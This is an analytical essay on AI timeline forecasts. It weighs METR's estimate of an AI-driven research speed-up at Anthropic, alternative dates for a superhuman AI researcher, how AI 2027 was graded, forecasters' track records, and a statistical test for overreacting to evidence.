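Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimates to estimate that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, attributing about 80% of the extra pace to AI (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). That speed-up came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the group's most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

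The group then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in several ways.

| Method | Date | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Nobody measures research taste directly |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much AI was helping a year ago |
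| Extend Anthropic's graph of how far AI automates its research tasks | Late 2027 | The last tasks may be the hardest |
| Tom Davidson's simple takeoff model | Some time in 2027 | Assumes that better software alone is enough for a takeoff |
| Extend staff's self-reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 | Relies on the Slack polls |
| Keep only the full model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 | Relies on the model that failed to expect the speed-up |

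The straight-line forecast for research taste is the most interesting of these because it doesn't assume that progress will accelerate further. At the recent pace, AI would reach the level of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. The group still has to estimate how good AI's judgement is today and how good it needs to become, and the failed research projects described earlier are a reason to doubt that the gap is small.

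The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on Anthropic's data from the past year. If Anthropic's progress was unusually fast that year, most of the forecast dates are too early for the same reason.

The group got the February date by filtering the full model's thousands of runs, keeping only those in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast in November. In the median remaining run, AI's research taste had matched a median researcher's by September 2026. This fits poorly with METR's finding that AI can't yet make major advances on its own in the parts of training that matter most, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" there.

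When a model gave less than 4% to something that then appears to happen, the model itself may be at fault. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that it was badly wrong, and that a better model would have given the speed-up a 30% chance. The probability that the model is badly wrong is now

(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.04) ≈ 45%.

Filtering assumes that this probability is zero, because it keeps the model's structure and selects the rare settings that fit the surprising finding. The group reports the February date but doesn't adopt it. It has started looking for what the model got wrong but has no firm conclusions yet.

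A second data point shows how unstable the date is. When the group kept only the runs that also had an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 in May, the model's forecast became later. Most of the runs that reached 1.7 in November had climbed even more steeply, and the May requirement removed many of those. The climb from 1.2 to 1.7 is still steep, because the part above 1 grew 3.5-fold in six months, from 0.2 to 0.7. If it did so again, progress would be about 3.5 times the historical pace by May 2027. But the May figure is also a rough estimate, and two rough estimates are little evidence of the curve's shape.

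### Google's account of its own pace

If AI's help is now the main reason for faster progress at Anthropic, other companies with strong models should be speeding up too. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. When one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above trend, Google credited more computing power and organisational investment.

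At the end of November, by contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both accounts could be accurate. AI's help might have become important in the weeks between them, or it might be a major factor even though the pace hasn't changed much, for instance because progress would otherwise have slowed. The October account deserves more weight for now because it includes measurements, while the interview gives only an opinion. But the October account covers an earlier period, and the next index figures from Google would be more useful than either.

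Google's recent success is some evidence against the idea that AI's help decides who leads. Anthropic has supposedly made two years of progress in one, so a competitor still moving at the old pace should have fallen a year further behind. But Tadepalli notes that Google's best public model was far weaker than Anthropic's six months ago and is now roughly even with it. Google may have caught up by spending more on computing power or by copying others' methods, which is easier than discovering them. Anthropic may also be further ahead with models it hasn't released. Still, these results make it harder to treat Anthropic's past year as the pace of the whole field, and they fit the 1.4 for all developers better than the 1.9.

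### How far the date should move

The safest conclusion is that Anthropic has been improving its models faster on well-specified tasks, probably by a factor of 1.4 to 2, and that AI is responsible for a meaningful part of this. The evidence includes the index, the code figures and Anthropic's private estimates. If the speed-up were near 1.1, the bottom of METR's range, most of this evidence would have to be misleading.

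The table shows how faster progress would change the arrival date of a milestone that was four years away at the old pace. The new pace stays constant in each row.

| Speed-up | New date |
|---|---|
| None | December 2030 |
| 1.1 | July 2030 |
| 1.4 | October 2029 |
| 1.9 | January 2029 |
| 2.9 | April 2028 |

The finding should therefore move a forecast of the end of 2030 roughly one to two years earlier. Even the fastest pace in METR's range doesn't bring the date into 2027. A 2027 date would require the pace to keep rising, or the milestone to be closer than the forecast assumed. Both may be true, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, but neither follows from the measured speed-up.

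This also explains why forecasters who expected automated research around 2028 have better reason to talk about 2027 than those who expected it in the 2030s. At 1.9 times the old pace, a milestone that was two years away would arrive in about 13 months, in January 2028. Slightly more acceleration would bring it into 2027.

The case for moving the forecast date of superintelligence is less certain than the case for moving that of automated research. METR's estimates cover tasks with clear goals, and Tadepalli argues that they contain no evidence about the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that beats top experts at everything. Sceptics have always seen the main obstacle in that step, for example because data from fields outside AI research is slow to collect. Someone who expected automated research in 2030 and superintelligence five years later might now expect them in 2029 and 2034.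 Someone who expected superintelligence to follow automated research within a few months has reason to move both dates into the 2020s.

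## Have forecasters reacted too much or too little?

Large forecasting panels have underestimated AI progress over the past year and a half, which suggests that they react too slowly to evidence of fast progress. The AI Futures Project may react too strongly, since it moved its forecast dates later by years during 2025 and then earlier by years during 2026.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd compared forecasts from 2025 with what happened by October 2026. Many of the forecasts came from the LEAP panel, and others were his own earlier predictions or those of company leaders. Several were wrong, including those for FrontierMath, where almost everyone's forecast was far too low.

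| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the panel's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

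Three of Todd's own formal forecasts were within the range he had given, and the two that missed were much too low. His forecast that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may still turn out too high. Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they expected within six months took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a worse record. Of the five well-known predictions it had resolved by August, four had missed, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, and it counts a prediction as a miss even if it comes true a few months late.

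Todd also chose his questions, and the misses aren't independent. Anyone who shared his doubts about the faster trend since 2024 would have forecast too low on every benchmark, so the table is closer to one piece of evidence than four.

People who follow AI closely did better on some of the same questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, recruited mostly through a newsletter and social media, who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. They were too high on one coding benchmark (88% forecast, 81% actual) and too low on a cybersecurity benchmark (62% forecast, 82% actual). Their worst miss was the revenue of three companies, which they forecast at $16 billion and which reached $30.4 billion.

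The survey also compared participants who expected AI to beat humans at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. So we can learn little about whose timeline is right from a good record on next year's benchmarks, since two people can predict the same scores and still have timelines that differ by decades.

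### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made enough numerical predictions for its authors to grade their own forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast each measure was moving compared with the scenario. A score of 1 means the measure is moving as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast.

For 2025 as a whole, they estimate that progress ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, though they consider that a worse guide. By July 2026 they had raised their main estimate to about 75% based on newer data, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%.

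The average covers some very different results:

| Measure | *AI 2027*'s prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion in late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | The curve on the published graph | 66% of the predicted pace |

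The last grade would be 104% rather than 66% if Lifland and Kokotajlo had used a typical run of their 2025 model. They say the published graph contained an error, but readers saw that graph, so 66% is the fairer grade for the forecast as published.

The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up software research. In the comments on a Second Thoughts post, Kokotajlo explained that this came mainly from a mistake about the starting point. Suppose the scenario had the speed-up growing from 1.3 to 1.6, and the forecasters later decide that it started at 1.1 and has reached 1.35. It has risen by 0.05 of the expected 0.3, or 17%, if measured from the original starting point, but by 0.25, or 83%, if measured from the corrected one. The growth was nearly as fast as predicted, but AI was further from automating research than the forecasters had thought.

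Progress has been about as fast as Kokotajlo expected and considerably faster than Lifland's median of 2031 implied, so the scenario's grade of 75% doesn't mean that the forecasters were too bullish. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, but the scenario described his most likely year instead. Its takeoff began about 21 months after publication and ended about 33 months after. At 75% of that pace, the takeoff would begin after 28 months and end after 44, running from August 2027 to December 2028, which is close to Kokotajlo's median.

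This calculation assumes that the pace holds through the takeoff, which nobody has observed yet. One commenter on the Second Thoughts post complained that *AI 2027* tells two stories, one of fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a huge leap afterwards. Accurate predictions in the first story are weak evidence for the second. The post argued that people who expect an intelligence explosion and people who don't would make much the same predictions until very capable AI arrives. Lifland replied that evidence could separate the two views earlier, but worried that people wouldn't change their minds without obvious evidence.

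### Later, then earlier again

The AI Futures Project has changed its main milestone several times, so for a fair comparison the table gives only median dates for one milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which the group treats as its definition of AGI.

| When stated | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
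| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | End of 2028 or later | January 2030 or later |
| November 2026 | Around the end of 2027 | Around the end of 2027 |

The April 2026 dates come from applying the shift of about a year and a half that the AI Futures Project reported. The August entries are limits inferred from the forecasters' dates for easier milestones. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of arrival before 2028, so either man's median could be somewhat before or after that date. In August the group began assuming no political slowdown, which could also explain a little of the change.

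Some of these moves had little to do with news about AI. The AI Futures Project attributes Lifland's move to 2033 partly to corrections in its own model, and his move to 2035 to early results from a new one. In April 2026, Kokotajlo was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That removed about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at the four-month doubling time he was using. The rest of the shift in his forecast came mostly from faster growth in AI's time horizon.

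Over a longer period, the two forecasters' records look different. Kokotajlo's median has stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030 since August 2021, and it is now close to where it was from late 2022 to January 2025. His forecasts might have been just as good if he had ignored the news for four years. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, 2050 in 2022 and 2038 at the start of 2024. Apart from the reversal in 2025, it has moved steadily earlier, as it would if he kept reacting too little.

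### A test for too much movement

If a forecaster is rational, the squared changes in their probability, p, should on average add up to the fall in uncertainty, measured as p × (1 − p). *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) turns this rule into a test for too much movement, which works even when nobody knows what the right forecast was.

Suppose a forecaster's probability that superintelligence arrives before 2030 goes from 0.5 to 0.3, then to 0.45 and then to 0.7.

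| Change | Squared change | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.3 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |
| 0.3 to 0.45 | 0.0225 | −0.0375 |
| 0.45 to 0.7 | 0.0625 | 0.0375 |
| Total | 0.125 | 0.04 |

The forecaster moved about three times as much as the fall in uncertainty justifies. The first change balances exactly, as any change from 0.5 does. Most of the excess comes from the second, when the forecast went back towards 0.5 and the forecaster became less certain. In general, the excess from a change from p to q is

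(2p − 1) × (p − q),

which is positive whenever a forecast moves back towards 0.5. A forecaster who overreacts and then has to retreat will do that again and again.

But a rational forecaster could easily produce this series. A rational forecaster at 50% has up to a 71% chance of ever falling to 30% (0.5 ÷ 0.7), and one at 30% has up to a 43% chance of later reaching 70% (0.3 ÷ 0.7). Multiplying the two gives up to a 31% chance of making both moves. Based on simulations, Augenblick and Rabin suspect that the squared changes in a single series starting at 50% would have to total about 1.3, ten times the total here, before anyone could reject rationality with 95% confidence.

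The test works much better on many forecasts together than on one. When Augenblick and Rabin applied it to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by over 3,000 people, they found 20% too much movement on average. People who changed their forecasts too much on one question tended to do so on others.

Whether people overreact also seems to depend on how close the outcome is. The option prices that Augenblick and colleagues studied moved too little or about the right amount in the last two weeks before the outcome, after moving too much earlier. If forecasts of AI behave like that, people will overreact to each new model while superintelligence is far off, and then react too slowly when it is close. The same research also fits panels that underestimate a long run of progress, because its participants reacted too little to the number of signals they saw.

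The test can't be run on the dates in the table above. Augenblick and Rabin prove that it fails for a series of expected values, because nobody can judge whether a change is large without knowing how wide the range of possible outcomes is. Medians have a similar problem. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to arrival by the end of 2030 and 2% to each year after that. If the first figure falls by only six percentage points, to 44%, the median moves three years later, to the end of 2033. Lifland's distribution has an especially long tail, so his four-year shift in 2025 may have been a modest change of view. Testing the group would require its probability for one fixed date at every update.

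### Should everyone move their dates earlier now?

Forecasters who know that the dates they predict are usually too late should correct for this before the next surprise. The bias also seems to be older than Todd's 18 months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that participants in a 2022 tournament underestimated AI's scores on several benchmarks, and that superforecasters underestimated them the most.

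Other records don't show a general bias towards late dates. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted when 32 milestones would be reached, and concluded that overall they had got the speed of progress "just right".

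Predictions of human-level AI have a much worse record, and they have erred in the opposite direction, by expecting it too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Today's forecasters have benchmark trends to extend and Simon had none, so his failure isn't strong evidence against them. But it shows that an expert can easily mistake progress on some tasks for progress on all of them.

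However, this record would look bad even if forecasters had no bias. Until human-level AI arrives, only forecasts that were too early can be proved wrong. Simon's forecast failed in 1985, but a forecast of 2047 can't be proved too late unless human-level AI arrives before then. Counting the misses so far therefore exaggerates how often forecasters are too early.

A sensible correction would apply only to the kind of progress a forecaster has underestimated. Suppose someone expects superintelligence in six years, with three years for AI to master measurable tasks and three for everything else. If AI has been reaching the benchmark scores they forecast in three quarters of the expected time, the first part shrinks to 2.25 years and the total to 5.25. Shortening both parts would give 4.5 years, but the benchmark results don't support shortening the second part.

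The size of the correction also depends heavily on which misses the forecaster uses. The LEAP experts' median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2050, about 24 years after they answered. Cutting those 24 years by a quarter gives 2044. On FrontierMath, AI took about a year to get close to a score that Todd had expected around five years later. Even a smaller speedup than that, with AGI arriving four times as fast as the experts expected, would give 2032. Most of the misses probably justify a cut closer to a quarter, which would still leave the panel's date well after the AI Futures Project's.

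Lifland's August forecast shows that a correction can backfire. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he predicted a later arrival for the Automated Coder than the group's model did, partly because a similar adjustment to the group's previous model had turned out well. Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic moved him toward an earlier date.

Forecasters should also check whether they have already made the correction. Todd says he had fixed his main mistakes by the end of 2025, so moving his dates again for the same misses would count them twice. The same goes for the AI Futures Project, which already assumed the faster pace when it set its November dates. The LEAP panel has more reason to change its AGI forecasts, since it made the last ones before the autumn's results in mathematics and METR's report.
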